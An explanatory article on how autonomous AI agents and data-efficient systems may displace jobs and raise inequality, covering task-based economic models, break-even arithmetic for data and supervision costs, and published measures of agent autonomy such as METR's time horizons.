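# Job loss and economic inequality from efficient autonomous decision systems

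## What are autonomous decision systems, and how can they change jobs?

An autonomous decision system is software or a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include a self-driving taxi and a program that reads an insurance claim and pays or refuses it. Many of the newest are AI agents, which run on a general AI model (the kind behind chatbots) and use software tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. Employers already pay people to do much of this work. Economists were studying how automation affects jobs, pay and the distribution of income long before AI agents existed, and their answers depend a good deal on how much a system costs to train and supervise.

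An advisory system may be just as capable as an autonomous one, but it only gives suggestions to a person, who does the work and decides. A company can run customer support either way. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. With an advisory system, an employee sees the message alongside a draft reply and the relevant line of the refund policy. The employee corrects the draft, decides that the company owes a refund, pays it and sends the reply. With an autonomous system, the software receives the message, looks up the order, checks the policy, issues the refund, writes to the customer and closes the case without anyone's approval. An employee may review a sample of closed cases the following week, or handle cases that the software passes on.

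The line between advisory and autonomous systems is blurrier in practice. If an employee has to click "approve" on four hundred refunds a day, the system is advisory mostly in name. The same product can also refund cheap kettles on its own and only recommend refunds for expensive ones. So "advisory" and "autonomous" describe a particular use of a system better than the product itself.

### Less data, less watching

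"Efficient" has two meanings in this subject, and they can come apart.

Data efficiency is how few examples or trials a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, wrote it as a function. Let f(d) be the performance that a system reaches with an amount of data d. A more data-efficient system gets from d what the old one got from some larger amount g(d):

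f_efficient(d) = f(g(d)), where g(d) > d

As a result, people with little data can reach a level of performance that used to require a lot of it, which Tucker and his co-authors call the access effect. People who already had plenty of data get better performance from it, which they call the performance effect. For support desks, the access effect might let a shop with two thousand old messages train a system that only a telephone company with millions could have trained before.

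Supervision is the human time spent instructing, watching, checking or correcting a system. Part of it is the verification cost, the time it takes to establish that a system's finished work is right. A system can learn from little data and still need a lot of supervision. For example, it might learn a refund policy from twenty examples but get one refund in fifty wrong, in ways that only a person would notice. The company then has to check every refund, so its staff check answers instead of writing them. The need for data and the need for supervision have both held automation back, so a reduction in either matters for jobs.

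Researchers working on data efficiency saw early that their work could affect jobs. Many of them worked on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and reward, often over an enormous number of trials. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring papers to include a statement of their "broader impact", good and bad, and some of these statements mentioned jobs. *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (Lee, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that learned simulated movements from fewer trials. After 100,000 steps of practice at making a cheetah-like figure run, it scored 460 points, while the two best rivals scored 344 each. Lee, Guo and colleagues reasoned that needing fewer trials makes it more feasible to train real robots directly, and that one risk was "shifts in skill demand and thus structural unemployment", which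 is lasting unemployment that arises when people's skills no longer match the jobs on offer.

In *Borrowing From the Future*, Zhu, Izzo and Ying (2020) expected underprivileged people to suffer most from a shortage of low-skill jobs. They were thinking more of automation by reinforcement learning than of data efficiency itself, and wrote that "the exacerbation of social inequality is an inherent risk of any new technology". *Thalamocortical motor circuit insights for more robust hierarchical control of complex sequences* (2020), a paper on how robots might learn long sequences of movement, argues that if robots come to do many of today's jobs, only their owners will benefit unless society finds a way to share what the robots produce, perhaps through a universal basic income.

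These passages are useful as history but have very little value as forecasts, since NeurIPS required authors to write a statement and most submissions spent about 100 words on it. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read the statements from 300 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers of 2020 and found that only 19 (6.3%) discussed effects on employment or work. Ninety discussed efficiency, mostly as a technical benefit, and some of those did not connect it to any effect on society.

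Later papers have repeated the remark. *SFP* (2022) links better data efficiency to faster automation and a possible loss of equality, but also notes that cheaper methods are open to people with fewer resources. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) adds that robots that need fewer demonstrations and systems that need little human supervision may displace workers. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), researchers gave AI agents up to ten hours to build a cheap program that could replace an expensive model on large repetitive workloads, and noted that such cheaper automation could displace human work.

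Some large companies now acknowledge in public documents that AI could displace workers. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes IBM's ethics board on job displacement through AI agents and JPMorgan Chase's annual report on displacement through automation and AI generally. No company in the sample acknowledged the related risk that power and benefits become concentrated in a few hands.

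### Jobs as bundles of tasks

These statements don't explain how a program that learns faster could lower somebody's wage. The standard explanation comes from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), whose *Automation and New Tasks* divides jobs into tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Making a shirt, in their example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport, and at any given time people do some of these tasks and machines do the rest. A customer support job can be divided in the same way. Someone has to read the message, find the order, judge what the company owes, send the money, calm the customer down, and perhaps tell the warehouse that a batch of kettles is cracked.

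In this model, automation moves tasks from people to machines, which affects the demand for labour in two ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when a machine takes over a task. The people who used to do that task then compete for the remaining tasks with the people already doing them. The productivity effect is the rise in demand that comes from cheaper and greater output. If support costs less, the company can cut its prices and sell more kettles, and it then needs more people for the tasks that machines do not do. The productivity effect is not necessarily larger than the displacement effect.

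The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money automation saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore conclude, contrary to most popular debate, that brilliant machines threaten wages less than "so-so" ones, which are just good enough to replace people but hardly cheaper or better. They give automated customer service as a probable example. That judgment was about the systems of 2019, but the reasoning still applies. It also implies that the same technology can have different effects in different places. Replacing a support worker saves less where wages are low, so the productivity effect is weaker there, although the displacement is just as large.

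Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings labour back into production. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. For example, software eliminated some clerical work but created work in programming, database design and computer security. Without this effect, the model would predict that people keep losing tasks to machines indefinitely.

They estimated that from 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.7% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. These figures cover automation of every kind, including robots and office software, and they stop before AI agents. The displacement figures are also inferred. When workers' share of an industry's income fell by more than wages and capital costs could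 explain, the method counted the remainder as displacement, so anything else that reduced that share, such as weaker unions, would also be counted as displacement.

In the model, greater efficiency can let machines take over new tasks or improve how they do tasks they already perform, and these changes affect workers differently. If better data efficiency lets machines do a task for the first time, people lose that task, and both the displacement and productivity effects apply. If the new system only replaces an older machine, such as a worse phone menu, nobody loses work, and what remains is mostly the productivity effect, which helps workers. Cheaper supervision also has mixed effects, because it increases the savings on tasks that machines already do but removes the paid work of checking them.

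### The wage formula

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Multiply it by total output and the result is the total wage bill. Divide by the number of workers and the result is the average wage:

wage = labour share × output per worker

This holds by definition, whatever the technology. It becomes informative once the task model specifies the labour share. In the model's simplest case, each task accounts for a fixed share of the value of output, however cheap it becomes to perform, so the labour share is the proportion of tasks that people do.

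Suppose people do 60 of an economy's 100 equally valuable tasks and receive 60% of its output. If output per worker is 100, the wage is 60. If machines then take over ten more tasks, the labour share drops to 50%, and output per worker has to exceed 120 for the wage to rise above 60. A 10% increase in output per worker would be a large gain for most economies, but the wage would still fall to 55 because the increase is too small to offset the drop in the labour share.

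| What happens | Tasks people do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 of 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Machines take ten tasks, output rises 10% | 50 of 100 | 110 | 55 |
| Machines take ten tasks, output rises 20% | 50 of 100 | 120 | 60 |
| Machines take ten tasks, output rises 30% | 50 of 100 | 130 | 65 |
| Output rises 10%, and five new tasks for people replace five old machine tasks | 55 of 100 | 110 | 60.5 |

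In the last row, five new tasks are enough to turn a pay cut into a very small rise, even if they add nothing to output themselves.

The wage rises only if output per worker grows by a larger factor than the labour share shrinks by. The growth required also increases as automation continues. Output per worker must grow by more than 20% when the number of tasks left to workers falls from 60 to 50, by more than 50% when it falls from 30 to 20, and by more than 100% when it falls from 20 to 10.

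The example assumes that everybody stays in work and only pay adjusts, which seldom happens in real labour markets. Acemoglu and Restrepo leave open how a change in the wage bill divides between pay and employment. If employers could not cut pay below 60 and output held up despite the job losses, the wage bill in the second row would pay for about 92 of every 100 workers.

Averages hide who gains. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) traces how customer-service chatbots affect different groups of people. Support staff lose out, many of them in the United States, India and the Philippines, in formal jobs with predictable hours. The new jobs go to software engineers, salespeople and product managers, who mostly have degrees and live in a few places. There are fewer of these jobs because one chatbot company can serve many clients. The company that buys the chatbot may lower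 its prices and hire elsewhere, but its competitors may shrink, and it rents less office space. Former support staff then look for other work and push down pay there, while engineers' pay and the owners' returns rise. Klinova and Korinek concluded that inequality would probably rise, based on reasoning through these steps without measuring any of them.

### Losing a task, losing a job, and the job that never appears

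People often speak of automation "taking jobs" when they mean one of several quite different events. Picture a support team of thirty.

Suppose software takes over a customer support team's password resets and questions about late parcels. Everyone on the team loses some tasks but keeps their job. The remaining work may be more interesting, or it may consist mostly of dealing with angry customers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists retraining, closer monitoring, altered career ladders and pressure on wages as possible effects on people who stay employed. It also cites a 2019 estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that about 14% of jobs were highly automatable and another 32% likely to change substantially over ten to twenty years. The estimate covers all kinds of automation and concerns what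 machines could do. Economists call measures of this type exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Exposure figures do not measure job losses, though headlines regularly treat them as if they did.

Jobs are then lost only if the employer decides it needs fewer than thirty people. Advisory systems can also lead to job losses. Klinova and Korinek describe a tool that lets each worker produce 10% more an hour, so the same output takes roughly a tenth fewer people. If the firm cannot sell more, it may let the surplus workers go. If it cuts its price and customers buy a lot more, it may keep everyone or even hire. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The extra sales outweigh the saved labour only if the elasticity is above 1. The same arithmetic applies to an autonomous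 system, but it saves more labour per case, and extra sales create fewer jobs because the process needs fewer people.

The company could also stop hiring instead of dismissing anyone. Suppose six of the thirty leave in an ordinary year, for other jobs or retirement, and the manager does not replace them. By the end of the year the team is down to twenty-four, with no redundancies, severance pay or news coverage. A growing firm can instead keep the team at thirty while its number of customers doubles. The people who lose out are those who would have applied, often young people looking for a first job, and they have no former employer to blame. Layoff counts do not include them, so economists can detect the effect only by comparing actual hiring with an estimate of what it would have been without the system.

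## How does the need for data limit automation?

A machine may be able to do a task and still not be worth buying. Exposure figures don't include the machine's cost. Much of that cost comes before the system handles any cases, because somebody has to collect examples of the task done properly, label them and train a model on them. This cost is fixed, so it is the same for a hundred cases as for a million, while wages grow with the number of cases. A firm therefore needs enough work of one kind to spread the fixed cost over, and many firms don't have it.

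Suppose a shop pays $20,000 a year in wages for one task, checking photographs of returned goods for damage. A system that took over the task would save $100,000 during a working life of five years. If the examples that it needs cost $200,000, the shop should go on paying people, however good the system is. A better learning method might reverse that by needing only a quarter of the examples, for $50,000. So might a deal in which ten shops buy one system together and pay $20,000 each. In general, the system pays if

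data cost ÷ number of firms sharing it < yearly wage saving × years of use

| Case | Data cost per shop | Wages saved per shop | Result per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shop, $200,000 of data | $200,000 | $100,000 | loses $100,000 |
| Data need falls to a quarter | $50,000 | $100,000 | gains $50,000 |
| Ten shops share the system | $20,000 | $100,000 | gains $80,000 |
| Both | $5,000 | $100,000 | gains $95,000 |

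Cutting the data requirement to a quarter helps the shop exactly as much as finding three other shops to share with. This is the access effect described by Tucker and his co-authors, expressed in dollars. The calculations leave out the costs of engineers, computing and interest. Discounting future savings at 5% a year would reduce the $100,000 to about $87,000 without changing any of the answers.

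Data also goes out of date when the shop stocks new products or its customers buy new phones with different cameras. Suppose the shop has to spend $40,000 on new data every year instead of $200,000 once. It then spends twice the wage bill each year, so the system never saves money. If one $40,000 collection stayed useful for five years, the shop would come out $60,000 ahead.

The closer a system gets to perfect accuracy, the more data each further improvement takes. In many machine-learning systems, the error rate falls as a power of the amount of data. If it falls with the square root, cutting errors from 10% to 5% takes four times as many examples, and cutting them from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many. The shop may therefore do better to automate only part of the task. Suppose a system needs $50,000 of examples to do 80% of the checking, with staff doing the rest, and $200,000 of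 examples to do all of it. A shop buying the data alone does best with the cheaper system, which saves $80,000 and leaves it $30,000 ahead. Automating the last 20% would cost another $150,000 and save only $20,000. If ten shops share the data, that last step costs each of them $15,000 and still saves each $20,000, so automating the whole task is worthwhile.

### Estimates for computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made this kind of calculation for computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. They argued that exposure measures cannot predict the pace of automation because they capture only AI's overall potential to affect an area. *Rethinking AI's impact*, a news release from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that only about 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks were worth replacing with AI at the time. CSAIL also described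 this as about a quarter of the jobs in which vision is a key component. That description is mistaken, because the figure is a share of the pay for certain tasks, and most such jobs include plenty of other work.

Some of the same researchers wrote *The last mile problem in AI* for Brookings, an American think tank. They expect significant disruption at first, while firms automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate. They then expect automation to slow, because the remaining tasks have to wait for much cheaper AI or for new business models such as sharing.

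In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) asked how much of each task a firm should automate. Answering this requires two curves, one showing what each level of accuracy costs and the other showing how much human work it saves.

For the cost curve they ran experiments. They took an image model that had already learned to recognise 500 kinds of object and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. They did this in 80 settings. The model had to tell apart 2, 10, 100 or 500 categories, from between 13 and 1,300 images of each, and it came in four sizes. The results fit a formula of this form:

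remaining error = k × (A/D^a + B/T^b + C/M^c + G)

Here D is the number of images, T the amount of training and M the size of the model, and the other letters are estimated constants. Each extra image reduces error by less than the one before, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on the task. With two categories, a is 0.02, so doubling the images shrinks the data term by only about 1%. With 500 categories, a is 0.44, and doubling shrinks it by about 26%. A yes-or-no inspection system therefore soon gains little from more images, while a system that identifies animal species keeps improving.

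For the second curve, Li and colleagues treated a visual judgment as a reduction in uncertainty. Picking one of eight equally likely categories takes three yes-or-no questions. Suppose that a competent worker normally ends up with 0.2 of a question's worth of doubt, and that the AI's answer leaves 0.8. The AI has then done 2.2 of the 2.8 questions' worth of work, or 79%:

share of work replaced = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the AI leaves) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty a worker leaves)

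The supporting evidence comes from psychology experiments in which people's reaction times rise in step with the uncertainty of a choice. Applying this result to a real inspection is a large extrapolation because it assumes that a worker can pick up exactly where the AI stopped, but someone who receives a doubtful answer may have to look at the whole image again.

The table gives the share of the visual work that the fine-tuned systems replace. The larger system also uses a bigger model and trains for longer, so the improvement does not come from the images alone.

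| Categories to tell apart | Smaller system, 25,000 images | Larger system, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 10 | 86% | 96% |
| 100 | 70% | 89% |
| 500 | 35% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 64% |

Li and colleagues then applied the two curves to 420 vision tasks in 263 American occupations. To find out how accurate each system would have to be, they asked 3,778 people in 2023 how often workers make mistakes at the task and how often someone guessing blindly would. The paper calls the respondents domain experts, but they were online survey panelists who said they knew the occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgments and categories each task involves, and five researchers checked its answers.

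They assume that a firm collects a new set of images six times a year for five years, and that eight people label each image independently. At their default settings, each image in the training set costs about $6 over the system's life, so a set of 25,000 costs about $155,000. The engineering to build and maintain one system costs about $3.5 million over five years, excluding images. Needing only a quarter of the images would therefore save about $116,000 out of a total of more than $3.6 million. In this calculation, unlike the shop example, data is often a smaller obstacle than engineering. Data matters more when a task contains many separate judgments, such as the 20 or so checks in inspecting a light truck, because each judgment needs its own images while the engineering cost stays the same.

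That engineering figure comes from a single IBM project, which forecast time series and did not involve images. If coding agents have made such projects much cheaper, the paper's estimates for individual firms are too low.

### Eleven percent or nearly all of it

If every firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of the pay for this visual work is worth automating. Only 2.4% is worth automating fully, with a system that meets the required accuracy alone. The other 8.4% would be partly automated, with a person finishing the work. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because very few have a wage bill for one visual task that could cover $3.5 million. Those few are so large that they account for a tenth of the pay.

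Much more work becomes worth automating when firms share a system. If all the firms in an industry group use one system for the same task, 96.7% of the pay is worth automating. With one system for the whole economy, the figure is 99.6%, and 95.8% is worth automating fully. These figures are calculations of what would be cheapest, not observations of what firms have done.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this only where each firm pays for its own system. When firms share a system, full automation is the best choice almost everywhere in the model, for the same reason that the ten shops chose it. Even where partial automation is the best choice for an industry group, the AI does 93% of the visual work on average, so a firm that keeps people for the other 7% may need very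 few of them.

The estimate for shared systems assumes that firms with the same listed task can use the same system, although damage to a pastry looks nothing like damage to a circuit board. The study describes its economy-wide case as an upper bound. Even in that case, vision systems would be worth using for tasks that account for less than 4% of all American pay. Some occupations would be affected much more. Airport security screeners could lose 24% of their work time to shared systems, almost all of it to full automation, because they repeat judgments with few categories. Wildlife biologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks, but there are so many species that only about 6% would be automated, all of it partially.

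Li and colleagues don't reconcile their 11% estimate for individual firms with the earlier study's 23%, although they reuse its list of tasks and most of its cost framework. The earlier study considered only whether to automate a task fully or not at all. Allowing partial automation probably explains little of the gap, since it lowers the automated share of some tasks but makes others profitable to automate in part. The new accuracy experiments and updated prices are likelier causes. It is safer to treat the two figures as estimates from related models than as a decline over two years.

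Neither study covers language models, a serious gap when judging AI agents. But a general language model is already a shared system whose developer pays for training once and charges many thousands of firms by use, so its economics may be closer to the 96.7% case than to the 10.8% case. Li and colleagues note that such services exist for language models, but that shared systems built for one industry's tasks are still generally missing.

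### How few examples are enough?

Researchers used to measure data efficiency mainly on games and simulations. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, collected published results and found that the number of trials needed to reach a fixed score halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games, and every 4 to 9 months when programs controlled simulated bodies from images. Yet in pursuit of higher scores, the most ambitious projects went from using 200 million frames per game in 2015 (about 39 days of play) to 90 billion (almost 48 years). Frames from a simulator cost almost nothing, but a robot that breaks things while it learns, or a support agent that practises on real customers, could not use data so freely.

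These trends are weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which start from a general model that someone else has trained. For some tasks the firm needs no training examples, though it must still supply information about the case at hand. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) studied how businesses use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, when they build it into their own software. In 77% of the sampled transcripts the business delegated work to the model, usually a complete task, and in 12% it worked through the task together with the model. Delegation in this sense does not imply autonomy, since someone may still check the result before anybody acts on it.

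Customers who used Claude for complex tasks tended to send it long inputs. Because they pay by the amount of text, they have a reason to send no more than it needs, so Appel and colleagues took the long inputs as a sign that complex work requires a lot of background. A company's program code is easy to provide because it usually sits in one place where a model can read it. Planning a sales strategy for an important client is harder to automate because some of the necessary background is in the account managers' heads. Appel and colleagues expect that some firms will have to reorganise and spend heavily on their records before they can automate such work. This is a company's study of its own customers, and it uses the length of Claude's answers as a rough measure of complexity. Still, it suggests that for many office tasks the scarce data is now a description of how the firm works, and that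 labelled examples matter less.

### Recording people at work

One way to get a description of how a job is done is to record employees. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) cites a 2026 Reuters report that Meta would start capturing its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. It also cites a 2025 report in *The Information* that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of how professionals in every field do their daily work on their devices. Other companies have built simulated offices where AI can practise using an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser, or have hired lawyers, doctors and bankers to label examples. These press reports describe plans and practices, but they don't establish how many employers record their staff or how much better the resulting systems are.

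Recording staff as they work changes the break-even calculation because it produces training data as a by-product. Li and colleagues price each labelled image at the pay of eight people who judge it. An employer that records its staff gets one judgment free each time someone does the job, for as long as people keep doing it. One judgment is less reliable than eight, and it includes the worker's mistakes. But the shop with the $20,000 task might now pay for little more than software and storage, because its staff produce a training example with each return they check, for the same wage.

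### When work trains its replacement

Farboodi and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop, in which work produces data and data lets machines take over work. The economy consists of many tasks. Every unit of a task that anyone completes, whether a person or a machine, adds one unit to the stock of data about that task. The stock never shrinks. A machine's productivity at task i is

productivity = f_i × D_i^η

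where D_i is the stock of data, f_i is how readily machines learn that task, and η (eta), between 0 and 1, is the strength of the returns to data. If η is 0.2, doubling the data makes the machine about 15% more productive. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, the person or the machine.

The other important quantity is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, its relative use rises by σ%. The economy needs some of every task when σ is low but can replace some tasks with cheaper ones when σ is high. If data about one task is of no use for any other, the outcome depends on whether σ is above or below 1/η.

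When machines do two tasks that they learn equally easily, the ratio of the tasks' outputs in the model is the ratio of their data raised to the power σ × η. If one task has ten times as much data as the other and σ × η is 0.5, it produces only about 3.2 times as much. It therefore gains new data only about 3.2 times as fast, and its ten-to-one lead shrinks. If σ × η is 1.1, it produces about 12.6 times as much and its lead grows. The lead grows only when σ × η is above 1, which requires a σ above 5 if η is 0.2.

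When σ is at or below 1/η, machines end up doing practically everything. The economy keeps needing the tasks that machines do badly, so people keep doing them, and their work generates the data that machines lacked. Farboodi and colleagues describe this as labour training its own replacement. If every worker's productivity is set at 1, the wage is

wage = (total output × share of tasks that people do ÷ number of workers)^(1/σ)

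In the model, wages rise at first because output grows, then level off because people's share of tasks shrinks just fast enough to cancel that growth. Economists often expect workers to gain when their tasks are hard to replace with others. This holds in the model while machine productivity is fixed, but when it can improve, continuing demand for people's work eventually enables machines to learn that work.

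When σ is above 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how easily machines learn them, machines pull further ahead at the tasks they already do well. Firms use their machines for those tasks, so the other tasks never generate enough data to be automated, and people keep doing them. Wages grow without limit, but the owners of machines end up with almost all of the economy's income because their earnings grow faster than wages.

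This better outcome for wages disappears if data spreads between tasks. Data on writing emails might help a system write advertisements, and advertising data might help with another task. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if such chains connect all the tasks, machines eventually take over practically all of them, whatever σ and η are, and wages level off. But if data from software tasks mostly helps with other software tasks, machines there become so productive that firms concentrate their equipment in software, which can delay automation elsewhere.

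The takeover has a long tail. In the version where data does not spread and the number of machines is fixed, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in proportion to

time^(−η/(1−η))

With η at 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so halving people's remaining share of tasks takes 16 times as long as reaching that share did. In the simulation, this slow phase begins only when machines already do about 95% of tasks, and automation proceeds at a nearly constant rate before then. If people can also save and build more machines, automation is completed in a finite time and output grows explosively, but wages still level off.

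Nobody has measured σ and η for the whole economy, so the model cannot show which side of the line the real economy is on. It leaves out unemployment, and it lets every firm use all the data free of charge, whereas an employer that records its staff would probably keep the recordings to itself. It also converts an AI model's statistical error directly into economic productivity, an assumption the paper itself calls "substantial!" Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that data lasts forever. In Li and colleagues' model, firms replace their data six times a year. If data ages that fast, there might be too few fresh examples of tasks that people have stopped doing, and firms would have to pay people to keep producing them.

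A method that learns more from each example would raise f for every task in the model. Machines would take over sooner, but the dividing line would stay at 1/η. The effect might matter most for new tasks, which the main version of the model leaves out. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people would have an advantage in these tasks at first, because they need fewer examples than machines, but would lose it as data accumulated. The less data machines need, the shorter that advantage would last.

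## How much human supervision do these systems need?

An AI agent that runs on a general model may need no training examples, but somebody still has to explain the task, look over the result and deal with the failures. Whether a firm gains by delegating a task depends on how much all of this costs:

cost of a delegated task = machine cost + checking time × wage + failure rate × cost of redoing the work

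Suppose an employee does a task in an hour for $40, and an agent does it for $2 but fails one time in ten. After each failure the employee does the task from scratch, which adds $4 to the average cost. If the employee takes 10 minutes to check each result, the total is about $12.70. If checking takes 45 minutes, it is $36. Above 51 minutes, delegating the task costs more than having the employee do it.

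When checking is slow, a more reliable agent saves little. With 45 minutes of checking, halving the failure rate saves $2 a task, while halving the checking time saves $15. Checking time also changes the effect on jobs. With 10 minutes of checking, the employee spends an average of 16 minutes per task, including the occasional redo, and can complete almost four times as many tasks as before. With 45 minutes, the employee still spends 85% of the hour the task originally took.

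Checkers can also cost more than the people whose work the agent does. If only a senior colleague who earns $100 an hour can judge the result, 10 minutes of checking brings the total cost to about $22.70. Delegating to the agent loses money if checking takes more than roughly 20 minutes.

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. The example also assumes that the machine is cheap, which is not always realistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use agents, reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay. That is more than $75 an hour over an eight-hour day, though it often pays for several agents working at once.

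### How often people step in

The best public data on supervision come from software development. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined Claude Code, a coding agent that edits and runs programs for its user. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds.

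The long runs lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells the product, and the product's mix of users was changing quickly.

Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely than beginners to let the agent work without approving each step, and to step in when something goes wrong. Claude Code waits for approval before each action by default. Newer users turned this off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its runs compared with 5% for beginners. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

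Anthropic counted interruptions rather than minutes of supervision, so we can't use these figures for the checking time in the formula. Someone who interrupts less may still spend an hour reading the finished code. A later Anthropic study, of sessions up to April 2026, found that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. People may well spend less time supervising each task but more time supervising in total.

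To study uses beyond Claude Code, Anthropic sampled almost a million actions that agents took through its service for businesses and developers. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), probably because approving each of several hundred steps is impractical. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any checks that its customers made later.

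OpenAI's researchers still had to help their agents on long tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents now completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

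Delegating tasks to an agent can save money even if it fails more than half the time. For a three-hour task at $40 an hour, suppose the agent costs $10 and succeeds 46% of the time, checking takes 10 minutes, and a person redoes the failed tasks from the beginning. The average cost is then about $81 instead of $120. The saving depends on failures being easy to spot, and would disappear if checking took an hour and a quarter.

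### The length of task that agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the most widely cited measure of what agents can do alone. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, has each agent try every task six times, and fits a curve that can be written as

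chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. If β is 0.6, an agent with a five-hour horizon reaches 80% success only on tasks of about half an hour. A firm deciding how much of an agent's work to check cares about the half-hour figure at least as much as the five-hour one.

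The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and a result that a program can grade, and they need no knowledge of a particular company. METR therefore compares an agent's work to that of a new hire, and reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is graded as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

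Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks were in the first group could delegate them and check very little, but otherwise it has to check them all.

By May 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's time horizon test to measure. METR warned that month that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) estimated that the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. The rate of improvement is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the horizons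 could be off by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10%.

The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

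METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

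Inside companies, agents complete much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that agents complete at an 80% success rate in everyday use to estimates for the same models on METR's scale. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam derived the estimates from a different benchmark index, but the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own warning that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work.

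### When doing gets cheap and checking doesn't

If agents keep getting cheaper and more capable while checking their work takes as long as before, checking becomes most of the cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on this difference in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work). In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because checking takes human time and experience and some mistakes take months or years to show.

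The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples in the table are illustrations, not theirs.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Converting records from one format to another |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A long code change that nobody has time to read |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
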